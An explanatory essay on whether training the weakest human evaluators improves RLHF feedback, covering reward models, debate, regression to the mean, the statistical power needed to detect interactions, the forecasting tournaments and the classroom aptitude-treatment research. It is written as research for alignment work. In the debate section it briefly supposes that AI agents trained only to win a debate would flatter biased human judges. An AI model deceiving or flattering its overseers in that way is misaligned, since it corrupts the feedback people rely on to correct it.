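# Does training aimed at the weakest human evaluators improve the feedback used to train AI?

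## The proposal to train weak evaluators, and how to test it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it to turn a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The judgements come from annotators, people who label or compare AI outputs or other data for use in training. Some annotators judge better than others, and a few researchers have proposed training annotators to improve their judgements.

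A developer who takes up that proposal has to decide whom to train, and in what. Targeted training gives the course, or more of it, only to evaluators who score below a cutoff. Tailored training gives evaluators different courses according to their measured skills, errors or traits. "Evaluator" here means anyone who judges the quality of work, including journal reviewers and examiners as well as annotators. Both ideas have a long record outside AI. Psychologists and doctors have tried for some seventy years to fit teaching and treatment to the individual, and most of those attempts disappointed.

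### From a judgement to a trained model

RLHF starts with a prompt, say a request to explain a tax rule. The model writes two answers, and an annotator reads both and picks the better one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Once the developer has many thousands of labels, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will prefer. The usual kind of reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the developer adjusts it until the numbers fit the annotators' choices under this rule:

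P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. In the last step, the original model produces many new answers, and training strengthens whatever tendencies earned high scores from the reward model. No person reads most of those answers. The annotators' judgments, including their mistakes, reach the finished model only through the reward model.

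Systematic errors do far more damage than random ones. Random errors, such as a tired annotator clicking the wrong box, cancel out over many labels. But if an annotator always favours the longer answer, collecting more labels from the same person does not remove the error, and the reward model ends up giving high scores to long answers.

Developers have been replacing some human judges with automated ones to reduce cost and variability, according to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the data used in alignment training. The survey also reports that human raters often agree too little on complex reasoning and coding, which limits what a reward model can learn from them. That could be a reason to stop using human judges or a reason to improve them. Somebody still has to check the automated judges, and the obvious way is to compare their judgments with good human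 labels.

Training weak evaluators makes sense only for work that some people judge well and others badly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns plans to let AI agents carry out safety research, argues that human approval "does not indicate correctness" on vague, hard-to-supervise tasks. Where nobody can judge the work, there is no good evaluator whose level the weak ones could reach.

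### Where the proposal comes from

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued for studying human judges as well as AI systems. They reasoned that an AI system that learns what people want by asking them can go wrong because the answers are poor, and that only experiments on people can show how poor the answers are.

Their main example was debate, a training scheme in which two AI agents argue for rival answers to a question. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The developer trains each agent only to win. The hope is that honesty still wins, because the opponent can point out the flaw in a lie. If so, the judge can reach answers they could not have found alone, since following an argument is easier than coming up with one.

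The outcome then depends on the judge. A judge who drops a bias once it is exposed will favour the agent that exposes it, but one who enjoys having the bias confirmed will favour flattery, which agents trained to win will supply. Irving and Askell therefore suggested that debate may work only with judges above some threshold of ability. They called this threshold model "only intuition" and said it could be wrong because the range between failure and success could be very wide, or because the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even quite strong judges would fall short on many of them.

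The threshold model is the best theoretical reason to worry about weak judges, but if the threshold is real, training money should go to the judges just below it rather than to the weakest. Suppose debate works only with judges who score at least 70 on some test. A course that raises a judge's score from 65 to 73 turns a harmful judge into a useful one. Raising another judge's score from 45 to 60 is nearly twice the gain, but debate with that judge still fails.

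Irving and Askell listed questions for social scientists, including how good a randomly chosen person would be at judging and whether skill in judging one subject carries over to others. They asked whether one can tell good judges from bad, preferably without needing the true answers, for example by checking whether they agree with other judges or with people who had longer to think. They also asked whether practice, peer review, lessons on bias or courses in mapping out arguments would make people better at judging. Besides training, they mentioned that a developer could remove people whose data stay poor, provided the filter does not bias the pool too much, or could give the better judges more weight or a supervisory role.

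Targeted training combines two of those questions by finding the bad judges and then training them. Irving and Askell kept the questions separate, asking whether training works but leaving open who should get it.

Their own informal trials point to another remedy, changing the debate format. In one debate between two experts on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. Rather than train the judge, the researchers changed the rules so that judges could ask questions throughout, and in the next debate every judge picked the honest expert. Two debates prove very little, but the new format seems to have fixed a problem that at first looked like a weak judge.

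The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since taken up this line of research. Its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, inspired in part by Irving and Askell, treats systematic human error as a problem in the design of the whole feedback process. It proposes studying eight things: weighting judgements by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters, letting raters talk first, giving them more time, finding surface signs that an answer is trustworthy, letting raters question the model, giving them weaker AI assistants, and setting two copies of the model against each other. The list does not include training the weak raters. The closest item is whether people can learn how much time a judgement deserves.

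Irving also co-wrote a 2026 AISI paper with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues. *AI alignment is a human problem* says that the central task is to "amplify" the human signals on which training depends. Its abstract lists five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-dependent judgement, disputed values, limited attention and throughput, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and checking that fails beyond the limits of people's expertise. The abstract does not call for targeted training either.

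The word "weak" causes some confusion in this literature. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, asks how "weaker agents" can supervise stronger ones. There the term refers to people in general, compared with a more capable machine, and not to differences between good and poor annotators. *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, also starts from the gap between people and machines, and looks for ways to combine the strengths of both in checking AI outputs. The proposal to train the weakest evaluators is therefore an inference from this work and needs its own evidence.

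### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A person who favours training the weak may be making any of these claims:

- Weak evaluators gain more than strong ones from the same training.
- Different evaluators need different training.
- Spending the training budget on weak evaluators gives the best final data.

Each claim needs a different trial. To test whether weak evaluators gain more, a researcher gives one course to a random half of the weak evaluators and a random half of the strong ones, then compares the gains. To test whether evaluators need different training, the researcher needs at least two courses and has to assign evaluators to them at random. The claim about the budget concerns a whole organisation's policy, so the trial has to measure the quality of the finished data for a given sum of money and compare training with the other things that money could buy.

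A developer could be wrong to give a course to weak evaluators even if they would gain more from it than strong ones. For example, a developer might have twenty evaluators and ten places on the course. Ten of the evaluators are weak, labeling correctly 60% of the time and producing 100 labels each. The other ten label correctly 80% of the time and produce 300 labels each, because the developer trusts them with more work. The course raises a weak evaluator's accuracy by 6 percentage points and a strong one's by 4.

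| What the developer does | Correct labels out of 4,000 |
|---|---|
| Trains nobody | 3,000 |
| Trains the ten weak evaluators | 3,060 |
| Trains the ten strong evaluators | 3,120 |
| Trains nobody and gives the weak evaluators' work to the strong ones | 3,200 |

The weak evaluators gain 50% more from the course than the strong ones, yet training them is still the worst of the three options for change. These figures are invented, and other figures could change the ranking. With equal workloads, for instance, training the weak evaluators beats training the strong ones. Moving work to the strong evaluators may be impossible if they have no spare hours, and unwise if the weak evaluators see things that the strong ones miss. Choosing between the options therefore requires facts about workloads, costs and the make-up of the pool, which a trial of who learns most from a course will not supply.

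Differences in what evaluators need also don't show that a developer should concentrate its training budget on the weakest. A strong evaluator may have a single fault, such as marking down any answer that admits uncertainty, and correcting it might be the best use of half an hour of training. If evaluators' needs differ, the lesson should match the fault, whoever has it.

### How to write down "it depends on the person"

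Psychologists have a standard way of stating these ideas, and Lee Cronbach was calling for research along such lines as early as 1957. An aptitude is any measured characteristic of a person that predicts success under a given treatment. It can be intelligence, or anxiety, or simply last month's score on the same task. An aptitude-treatment interaction (ATI) is a difference in a treatment's effect that depends on a person's aptitude. The simplest version looks like this:

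Y = b0 + b1·A + b2·T + b3·A·T

Y is the person's score after training and A is their aptitude. T is 1 for the course under test and 0 for the alternative, which may be another course or no course. The coefficient b1 is how much higher people with T = 0 score for each extra point of aptitude. The effect of the course on a person with aptitude A is their predicted score with T = 1 minus their predicted score with T = 0, which is b2 + b3·A.

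So if b3 is zero, the course does the same for everybody. If b3 is negative, its advantage shrinks as aptitude rises, and that is the claim that the weak gain more. The main effect, meaning the average effect over everyone who receives the treatment, is b2 + b3 times the average aptitude. (It is easy to mistake b2 itself for the main effect, but b2 is the effect on an imaginary person with an aptitude of zero.)

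Suppose a general course in judging answers leads to a final score of 40 + 0.5A, and a course aimed at specific errors leads to 55 + 0.3A, so b2 in the equation is 15 and b3 is −0.2. An evaluator who starts at 60 ends at 70 after the general course and 73 after the error-specific one. An evaluator who starts at 90 ends at 85 after the general course and 82 after the error-specific one. Both courses lead to the same score, 77.5, when 15 − 0.2A is zero, at A = 75. This is a crossover interaction, meaning that one treatment is best for some people and another is best for the rest.

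If the evaluators in this pool average 75, the main effect is exactly zero. A researcher who reported only averages would conclude that the choice of course makes no difference, and would be wrong about nearly everyone. This possibility makes tailoring attractive, but the benefit may be small. Suppose half the pool starts at 60 and half at 90. If everybody takes the same course, the average final score is 77.5, whichever course it is. If each half takes the course that suits it, the average is 79. Matching therefore adds only 1.5 points, and it requires a test to sort people first. If the test puts a quarter of each half on the wrong course, the benefit drops to 0.75 points.

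Changing one number changes the practical advice. If the error-specific course led to 55 + 0.4A and the general course stayed as before, the error-specific course's advantage would be 15 − 0.1A. That is 9 points for someone at 60, 6 for someone at 90 and 5 for someone at 100. The lines would meet only at 150, which is off the scale. This is an ordinal interaction, meaning that one treatment is best for everyone but its advantage varies in size. Weaker evaluators gain more from the better course, but everyone should take it, so there is no reason to sort people unless places are scarce. In that case, the questions about workload and cost matter again.

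The range of people in the study also matters. In the crossover example, if nobody started above 75, the study would show only an ordinal interaction, and the researcher would sensibly recommend the error-specific course for everyone. That recommendation would then fail with stronger recruits.

### Gains that would have come anyway

Targeted training tends to look more effective than it is. People picked for very high or low scores tend to score nearer the average next time even without training, which statisticians call regression to the mean. This happens because a test score reflects both skill and luck. The lowest scorers include people who judge badly and people who judge tolerably but had a bad day. Bad luck, unlike lack of skill, does not on average carry over to the next test.

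The size of the rebound depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. For a group chosen by its scores, the expected result on a second test is

expected retest = pool average + reliability × (group's first score − pool average)

Suppose a pool of evaluators averages 75% on a test with a reliability of 0.5, and a developer picks out a group that scored 60%. The group's expected score on a retest is 75 + 0.5 × (60 − 75), or 67.5%, a rise of 7.5 points without any training. If the developer had trained the group and it then scored 68%, a before-and-after comparison would show a gain of 8 points, of which only half a point would be due to the training.

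Strong evaluators also regress toward the mean, so a group that scored 90% on the same test should score 82.5% on a retest. If everyone took a useless course between the two tests, the weak group would gain 7.5 points and the strong group would lose 7.5, which is the pattern that believers in targeted training hope to see.

To separate the effect of the course from the rebound, researchers can choose the weak group first and then train only a random half of it. Both halves rebound by the same amount on average, so a difference between them can be attributed to the course. A longer test also reduces the rebound, though it does not eliminate it. By the standard formula, doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.5 raises the reliability to about 0.67, which lowers the expected rebound in the example from 7.5 points to 5.

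### Why trials so often miss interactions

A study can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real interaction. Most trials recruit enough people to detect a main effect, but detecting an interaction takes many more.

Suppose N evaluators take part and a random half of them get the course. Let σ be the spread (the standard deviation) of scores within each group. The main effect is a difference between two averages of N/2 people each, and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in it, is

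√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

For the interaction, the researcher splits the pool into a weak half and a strong half, works out the effect of the course in each, and subtracts one from the other. That involves four averages with only N/4 people behind each of them, so the standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The chance error in the interaction is twice that in the main effect. Interactions also tend to be smaller than main effects. If the course adds 5 points for the weak half and 3 for the strong half, the main effect is 4 points and the interaction is 2. Relative to its chance error, the interaction is then a quarter the size of the main effect. Because chance error falls only with the square root of the number of evaluators, detecting the interaction equally well takes 4², or 16, times as many people. With a spread of 10 points, about 200 evaluators give an 80% chance of detecting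 the 4-point main effect. The same chance of detecting the 2-point interaction takes more than 3,000.

Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect (6 points for the weak, 2 for the strong) would take only four times the sample needed to detect the main effect, so ordinary studies can detect very strong ATIs. Unreliable measures of aptitude increase the sample needed, because they put some people in the wrong half and shrink the measured difference between the halves. *Aptitude-by-Treatment Interactions in Research on Educational Interventions* (2018), a commentary by education researchers, discusses low power among other problems. It also recommends looking beyond straight-line interactions and measuring people more than twice. The advice about straight lines matters for the threshold model. If a course helps people in the middle most and those at either end little, the fitted b3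 can be near zero, and the researcher will wrongly report that aptitude makes no difference.

### The forecasting trials behind the "superjudges"

Irving and Askell were optimistic about training judges because of research on forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored tournaments in which university teams competed to predict world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, found a small group of amateurs who did far better than their peers and called them superforecasters. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar programme might find, train or assemble "superjudges".

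*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported the first two years of the tournament. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a certain date, and could revise them until the question closed. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not.

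People were randomly assigned to training. One course, which took about 45 minutes, taught them to imagine and question several scenarios. The other taught them to reason about probability by starting from how often similar events have happened, averaging several estimates, and watching for overconfidence. Both courses improved accuracy in the first year, the probability course more than the scenario course, and the probability course improved it again in the second year. Working in teams also improved accuracy. Training and teamwork interacted in the second year, when people who had neither did much worse than everyone else.

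In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) followed the training through all four years, counting only forecasters who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a given year.

| Year | Forecasters | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% (probability), 11% (scenarios) |
| 2 | 399 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
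| 3 | 213 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 233 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

This is an impressive main effect for less than an hour's teaching, and regression to the mean cannot explain it, because the researchers chose at random which forecasters to offer the training. But the training was not aimed at weak forecasters, and everyone who took a given course got the same lessons, whatever errors they tended to make.

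The trials tested whether training helps some people more than others. Chang and colleagues expected forecasters with greater cognitive ability to benefit more. In the first year, they found instead that the scenario course helped these forecasters slightly less, which they attributed to the best forecasters having little room to improve. In the three later years, they found no relationship between ability and the benefit of training.

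That is weaker evidence against an ATI than it sounds, because the trials can rule out only a very large interaction. In the second year, the gap between trained and untrained forecasters was almost six times its standard error. An interaction half as large as that gap, with double the standard error, would have been about one and a half standard errors, and the study would have had roughly a one in three chance of detecting it. In the third and fourth years, the chance was below one in ten. The trials also included few people who were weak in the ordinary sense, since Mellers and colleagues required at least a bachelor's degree for entry and nearly two thirds of their forecasters had some postgraduate training.

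When the project did select people by score, it selected the best. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2%, sixty people, in five elite teams of twelve. These superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) describes this yearly selection of top performers as the winning strategy, and notes that the elite did not regress towards the mean two years in a row. Irving and Askell cite the same lack of regression as a sign of lasting skill. Skill must explain a good part of the result, but the elite teams also worked under different conditions. Their members made 7.8 predictions per question on average, against 1.6 in ordinary teams, and could talk to the best forecasters in the tournament. The extra effort and these discussions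 could have hidden a fair amount of regression. A developer who copied this strategy would be spending on the strongest evaluators.

Researchers have since disputed whether the training improved forecasting ability. In 2024, Hauenstein and colleagues reanalysed the tournament data with a model that separates ability from strategy, meaning which questions people chose to answer and when they answered them. They concluded that training and teamwork had harmed ability. The original team reject that conclusion in a research proposal, the Mack Institute's *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*. They argue that choosing questions and timing answers well are among the skills of a good forecaster, and offer to run a joint study with their critics. Some evidence supports the original team. Mellers and colleagues compared forecasters within each question, to allow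 for differences in difficulty, and still found a benefit from training after accounting for when people first answered and how often they revised.

For forecasters, this dispute may be partly about what to call a skill, but it has practical consequences for annotators. The third-year version of the forecasting course explicitly taught people to select the right questions to answer. Annotators usually have to judge whatever comes up next and cannot wait three months for more news, so any part of the gain that came from choosing which questions to answer, and when, would not carry over. Forecasters also saw their scores and eventually learned what had happened, while a person comparing two answers about tax law may never find out which was right.

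## Matching teaching methods to pupils: the classroom studies since 1957

In the forecasting trials, everyone on a given course got the same lessons. Educational psychologists have spent much longer studying the alternative of measuring pupils first and then teaching them in different ways. Most of that research goes back to Lee Cronbach's 1957 speech as president of the American Psychological Association.

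### Cronbach's argument about payoffs

Cronbach (1957), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, complained that psychologists had split into two camps. Experimenters compared treatments, regarded differences between people as a nuisance, and in practical work looked for the one best method for everybody. Testers measured those differences, took the treatment as given, and in practical work looked for the people most likely to succeed under it. Cronbach thought each camp addressed only half of the problem, because a school or an employer has to decide which treatment each person gets.

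He framed that decision in terms of payoff, whatever result the decision-maker cares about, such as later achievement in science. For each treatment, one can draw a line showing the expected payoff at every level of aptitude. The best policy gives each person the treatment whose line is highest at that person's level. This can yield a higher payoff than giving everyone the treatment with the highest average payoff, which an experimenter would normally recommend.

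A test can predict success well and still not help a school choose a teaching method. Cronbach described such a predictor as valid but useless. Suppose pupils who score A on an entrance test score 30 + 0.6A in the final exam if they attend lectures, and 20 + 0.6A if they work through a workbook. The test is a good predictor, since a pupil who scored 80 will beat one who scored 50 by 18 points under either method. But lectures are 10 points better for every pupil, so the school should make the same choice with or without the scores.

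Cronbach suspected that general intelligence tests were like this. Because such a test predicts success in every subject, it tends to be little help in choosing a subject or method for a particular pupil. He wrote that a general intelligence test was "probably the wrong thing to use" for dividing pupils between college preparation and other studies, and that the right aptitude for this purpose had yet to be discovered. The same worry applies to an annotator's overall accuracy score. It may well identify who is weak, but if it predicts performance after every course about equally well, it is a poor guide to which course anyone should take.

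Cronbach's argument depended on interactions being real, and he cited an experiment by Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna as an example. Some children watched a sound film about a boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, and others read the text of the soundtrack. Average comprehension was about the same, but scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with learning from the film and only 0.30 with learning from the text. If comprehension scores were equally spread out in the two groups, a child one standard deviation above average on the mental test would do 0.47 standard deviations better with the film, and a child one standard deviation below average would do better with the text by the same amount. Showing the film to the top half and giving the text to the bottom half would raise the average by about 0.19 standard deviations, which would be a useful gain. Nobody could explain the result at the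 time, and because it came from a general mental test, it fit poorly with Cronbach's other point.

Cronbach saw a rival to this approach in what he called engineering psychology, whose ideal was to simplify a job until everybody could do it. If a clearer display lets short-sighted workers perform as well as the rest, there is no reason to test their eyes. AI feedback tasks can be redesigned too. Irving and Askell, for example, changed their debate rules so that judges could ask questions. If such changes work well enough, evaluators will need less tailored training.

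### The studies that seemed to prove him right

*Interactive Effects of Achievement Orientation and Teaching Style on Academic Achievement* (Domino, 1970; journal version 1971) reported the sort of experiment Cronbach had asked for. Domino used two scales from the California Psychological Inventory, a personality questionnaire. People who score high on "achievement via conformance" tend to do well when someone tells them clearly what to do, while those who score high on "achievement via independence" tend to do well when they can find their own way. Domino picked 100 students with extreme scores and assigned them to sections of an introductory psychology course.

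*Research on Aptitudes* (Snow, 1976) describes Domino's experiment, in which one instructor taught four sections, two in a structured style that emphasised conformity and two in a style that emphasised independence. Domino randomly divided the conforming students between the two styles, did the same with the independent students, and measured achievement in several ways. Both types of student did better under the style that matched their type, which is a crossover interaction. Domino had already seen the same pattern in ordinary college grades, after interviewing the instructor of every course his students took and classifying each course by the behaviour it encouraged.

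The experiment was good for its time. One instructor taught both styles, so the result could not be due to differences between teachers, but this left open whether another instructor could reproduce it. Choosing students with extreme scores made the interaction easier to detect, but the benefit would be smaller in an ordinary class, where most students score near the middle and have less to gain from either style.

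Dowaliby and Schumer found something similar with anxiety. In *Teacher-centered versus student-centered mode of college classroom instruction* (1973), they compared two versions of a junior college psychology course, one in which the teacher did nearly all the talking and one in which the teacher encouraged students to ask questions and contribute ideas. On two examinations, the more anxious students did better with the first version and the less anxious students did better with the second. Snow reports that Domino found the same in 1974 with an English course.

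These findings fit together because anxious or conforming students want someone else to provide the structure, while confident or independent students do better when they provide it themselves. Cronbach and Snow proposed a version of this idea, and a school could act on it by giving every pupil a short questionnaire and running two kinds of class.

### Peterson's four classes

"Structured" and "teacher-centred" can mean different things. A teacher can set out the material in a strict order and still have pupils talking for half the lesson. Penelope Peterson separated the two in a 1976 study, which Snow describes at length. She used videotaped models to train one teacher to teach a two-week social studies unit on alienation in four ways, combining high or low structure with high or low pupil participation. Four high school classes, with 94 pupils in total, each got one combination. Observers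 checked that the teacher taught each class differently.

On average, no combination of structure and participation was better than the others, but Domino's interaction appeared again on the conformity and independence scales. Independent pupils learned most with low structure and low participation, and conforming pupils learned most with high structure and low participation. Less obviously, independent pupils did next best when both were high, while conforming pupils who were also generally motivated did next best with low structure and high participation, perhaps because their classmates supplied the guidance that the teacher did not.

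Anxiety was a different matter. On its own, it did not interact with the teaching at all, and neither did verbal ability. Together they did. The class with low structure and low participation was much the best for some pupils and much the worst for others:

| | Low anxiety | High anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower verbal ability** | Worst condition | Best condition |
| **Higher verbal ability** | Best condition | Worst condition |

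So a school that followed Dowaliby and Schumer by moving its anxious pupils into structured classes would have helped the able ones and harmed the rest. Snow explained this in terms of arousal: able, anxious pupils need a teacher's direction to calm them, while less able pupils who are not anxious need a teacher's demands to rouse them. He admitted that it was less clear why less able, anxious pupils should do well when left alone, but suggested that their anxiety already kept them working and that they could work without being noticed. He may be right, but a theory in which anxiety can be too high, too low or about right could also fit many other patterns.

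Peterson also asked pupils what they thought of the teaching. Able, anxious pupils most liked the class with low structure and low participation, where they learned least. Able pupils with little anxiety also preferred the condition in which they did worst. This is a reason to doubt that annotators would choose the training that helps them most, although it is one small study and the essay test gave somewhat different results from the multiple-choice test.

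A more basic problem with the design is that each condition had only one class, so the effect of the teaching method could not be separated from anything peculiar to that class, such as a few disruptive pupils or a lesson just before lunch. Peterson also collected data from seven other classes, with 166 pupils, whose teachers taught in their own styles. Some of those classes fitted the predictions and some did not.

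A follow-up by Andrew Porteus, also from 1976, ran for a whole school year. One teacher taught economics and educational philosophy to 56 pupils at a private high school, and each course had a teacher-centred section and a student-centred section. Peterson's pattern combining ability and anxiety appeared again in both subjects, but at different times. In economics it was strongest on the first test and then faded, while in educational philosophy it was absent from the first test and strongest on the final essay. Domino's pattern appeared on only one of the economics tests.

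Porteus's teacher was partly responsible for the inconsistency. Not wanting pupils to fail, the teacher started leading discussions in the student-centred sections and gave extra evening help in economics. Snow used these changes and the greater difficulty of economics to explain when the interactions appeared and disappeared. That is also plausible, but Porteus had four aptitudes and eight outcome measures (three tests and an essay in each subject), which makes 32 simple interactions, not counting combinations of aptitudes. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of those would be significant by chance.

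### "None are yet applicable"

Cronbach and Snow spent years reviewing hundreds of such studies for their book *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977). Before it was published, Snow reported that they thought the evidence had clearly established that aptitude-treatment interactions exist. Some findings were plausible and some were replicable, but "few are well understood and none are yet applicable to instructional practice".

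Later writers have tended to remember only the second half. Lalley and Gentile (2009), in *Adapting Instruction To Individuals*, cite the book as evidence that replicable ATIs were "elusive or nonexistent". They add that treatments that work for one type of learner tend to work for the others. They do recommend adapting lessons to what learners already know, but that is a separate idea with its own research. Their reading is harsher than the verdict Snow reported, but it makes hardly any practical difference to a teacher whether an interaction doesn't exist or nobody knows how to use it.

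Snow and Cronbach had not given up on aptitude-treatment interactions (ATIs). They blamed much of the confusion on short experiments with a few controlled variables, which had neither the precision of a laboratory nor the realism of a school. They wanted researchers to test the few most plausible ATIs in large, long studies in real schools, while others worked out in the laboratory what the aptitude tests were measuring. Snow also pointed out that anyone who individualises teaching by giving two pupils different lessons assumes that each will do better with their own lesson than with the other's.

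Cronbach raised a deeper worry in *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1975). If the effect of a teaching method depends on anxiety, the effect of anxiety may depend on ability, as it did in Peterson's classes. That in turn may depend on the subject, the teacher or the time of year, as it seemed to in Porteus's. Cronbach called this "a hall of mirrors that extends to infinity". However many characteristics a researcher takes into account, another might reverse the result.

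Ten characteristics of pupils and classrooms make 45 pairs and 120 triples, and any of these combinations might affect which method is best. Each characteristic added to an interaction also doubles the chance error in measuring it. If a researcher divided 94 pupils evenly between two methods, and then into halves by ability and by anxiety, the three-way interaction would have a standard error of about 0.8 standard deviations, so it would have to be very large to be detected. Peterson's analysis used the pupils' exact scores, which makes an interaction easier to detect, but she compared four methods, which makes it harder.

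Cronbach also warned that "generalizations decay", meaning that a finding can be true when researchers make it and false years later because circumstances have changed. Circumstances change faster in AI development than they did in 1970s schools. A developer testing whether cautious and confident annotators need different courses might have new guidelines, new tasks and a new model to evaluate before the study ended.

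Despite the infinite regress, an interaction can still be useful if it is large and stable enough to hold under ordinary changes in the setting. A doctor can use the fact that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy without knowing everything else that changes the drug's effects. Cronbach's worry is a good reason to demand replications before building a system around an interaction.

### Learning styles

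While researchers were losing confidence in ATIs, a popular version of the idea spread through schools. It held that each pupil has a learning style, such as visual or auditory, and learns best from teaching that matches it. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) cites an earlier review that counted 71 schemes for classifying learners. It also describes a busy market in tests and training, in which one company charged about $5 per student for its questionnaires and $1,225 for a certification course.

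A journal commissioned Pashler and colleagues, a group of cognitive psychologists, to look for evidence. They first defined what would count as evidence. A study must sort learners into groups by style, randomly assign the members of each group to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same final test. The method that works best for one group must differ from the method that works best for another.

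The last condition rules out ordinal interactions, where everyone should get the same method. Crossing lines on a graph don't always meet this condition. If the teaching methods are along the bottom and each line represents a group of learners, the lines can cross even when one method is best for everyone, because the group that scores higher with one method can score lower with another. Crossing lines show that different learners do best with different methods only when the learners' styles are along the bottom and each line represents a method.

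It is fair to require a crossover as evidence for tailored training, but targeted training can be justified without one. Pashler and colleagues concede in a footnote that if a method benefits one group and leaves another unaffected, it may be worth sorting people and offering the method only to those who benefit. Snow had earlier made the related point that an interaction without a crossover can matter as much in practice as one with a crossover, depending on costs. So if a course helped weak evaluators and did nothing for strong ones, it would fail the learning-styles test, but giving it only to the weak ones would still be justified because it would save the strong ones' time. Pashler and colleagues found no real examples of this pattern in the research on learning styles either.

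Pashler and colleagues found only one study of learning styles that arguably met their conditions. Robert Sternberg and colleagues tested 324 gifted high school students and selected 112 whose strongest ability (analytical, creative or practical) clearly exceeded the other two. These students took a psychology course at Yale, in classes that emphasised one of the three abilities or memory. Students whose class matched their strength did better on two of three kinds of assessment. But the researchers removed outliers without giving specific reasons and did not report the plain average scores for each condition. Pashler's group called the evidence tenuous.

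Other well-designed studies found no benefit from matching. Massa and Mayer (2006) wrote an electronics lesson with two kinds of help screen, one with extra text and the other with diagrams. They tried almost 20 ways of separating verbal learners from visual ones, and none showed people learning more from the help that suited their type. With that many measures, chance alone might have produced a positive result, so the lack of one is quite informative. They also found that people's preference for words or pictures was barely related to their measured ability to use them.

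### A small average benefit and very few crossovers

Several reviewers have since pooled the research. Australian Catholic University's *Learning styles* describes a 2015 analysis by Peterson and Meissel of 15 studies that used one popular test of cognitive style. The average effects of matching were close to zero. Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025) summarises a larger review that drew on 17 meta-analyses. In the studies that tested matching, the average benefit was a negligible 0.04 standard deviations. In studies that correlated people's styles with their achievement, the average correlation was 0.24.

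Those two numbers illustrate Cronbach's distinction. A correlation of 0.24 means that people with certain "styles" tend to do somewhat better. The reviewers think this is largely because many questionnaires mix styles with study strategies, such as planning one's work, which may well help everybody. A school's questionnaire could therefore predict grades moderately well and still be useless for deciding who should get which kind of lesson.

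The most recent meta-analysis of the matching experiments themselves, from 2024, is more favorable to learning styles. Its 21 studies, with 1,712 participants in total, compared teaching that matched a participant's preference for seeing, hearing, reading or doing with teaching that did not. Matching improved results by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to nearly 0.6. This average benefit is about as large as that of many worthwhile changes to teaching, so it is now wrong to say there is no evidence at all for learning styles.

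The evidence is still weak. Only five of the 21 studies met the reviewers' quality standards, although the most common failing was not reporting how reliable the tests were. The lessons lasted a single session. Most of the studies also left out people whose style was unclear, who would make up a large part of any real class.

Participants' expectations could also account for some of the benefit. Participants usually filled in a questionnaire about their preferences shortly before the lesson, and may have tried harder when the lesson matched their answers. In a 2015 experiment, Moser and Zumbach gave students false results from a learning-styles test. The students did better with material that matched the false style, and gained nothing from material that matched their real one.

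Crossovers were uncommon. The reviewers counted one whenever matched teaching came out ahead for at least two styles on the same test, by however small a margin. This happened on 11 of 42 tests, or 26%, and those 11 came from seven of the studies. That may sound like partial support, but luck would produce about as many. If matching does nothing and the methods are equally good, matched teaching has an even chance of coming out ahead for visual learners and another even chance for auditory learners. Both happen together a quarter of the time. (If one method is better for everybody, the rate due to luck is lower, so a few of the crossovers may be real.)

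Matching can show an average benefit without many crossovers. In one of the experiments, with 62 learners of English, spoken definitions of new words beat written ones by about 2 standard deviations among the auditory learners and by about 1.4 among the visual learners. Averaged over the two groups, matching looks helpful, because the auditory learners gained more from the spoken version than the visual learners lost from the written one. This is an ordinal interaction, in which the same method is better for both groups but by different amounts. A teacher should have given everyone the spoken version, because matching would have made the visual learners worse off.

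When a lesson has pictures, letting pupils hear the words instead of reading them improves learning by about 0.7 standard deviations, which the reviewers noted is roughly twice the benefit of matching. A teacher can do that for the whole class without testing anyone. With the resources it would take to diagnose every annotator and write several courses, a developer could similarly write one course and improve it a good deal.

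### Narrower aptitudes

Researchers studying aptitude-treatment interactions (ATI) had better ideas than learning styles. The most popular was that weaker students need more structure, while stronger students do better with less. Giving weak evaluators special training rests on a similar hope.

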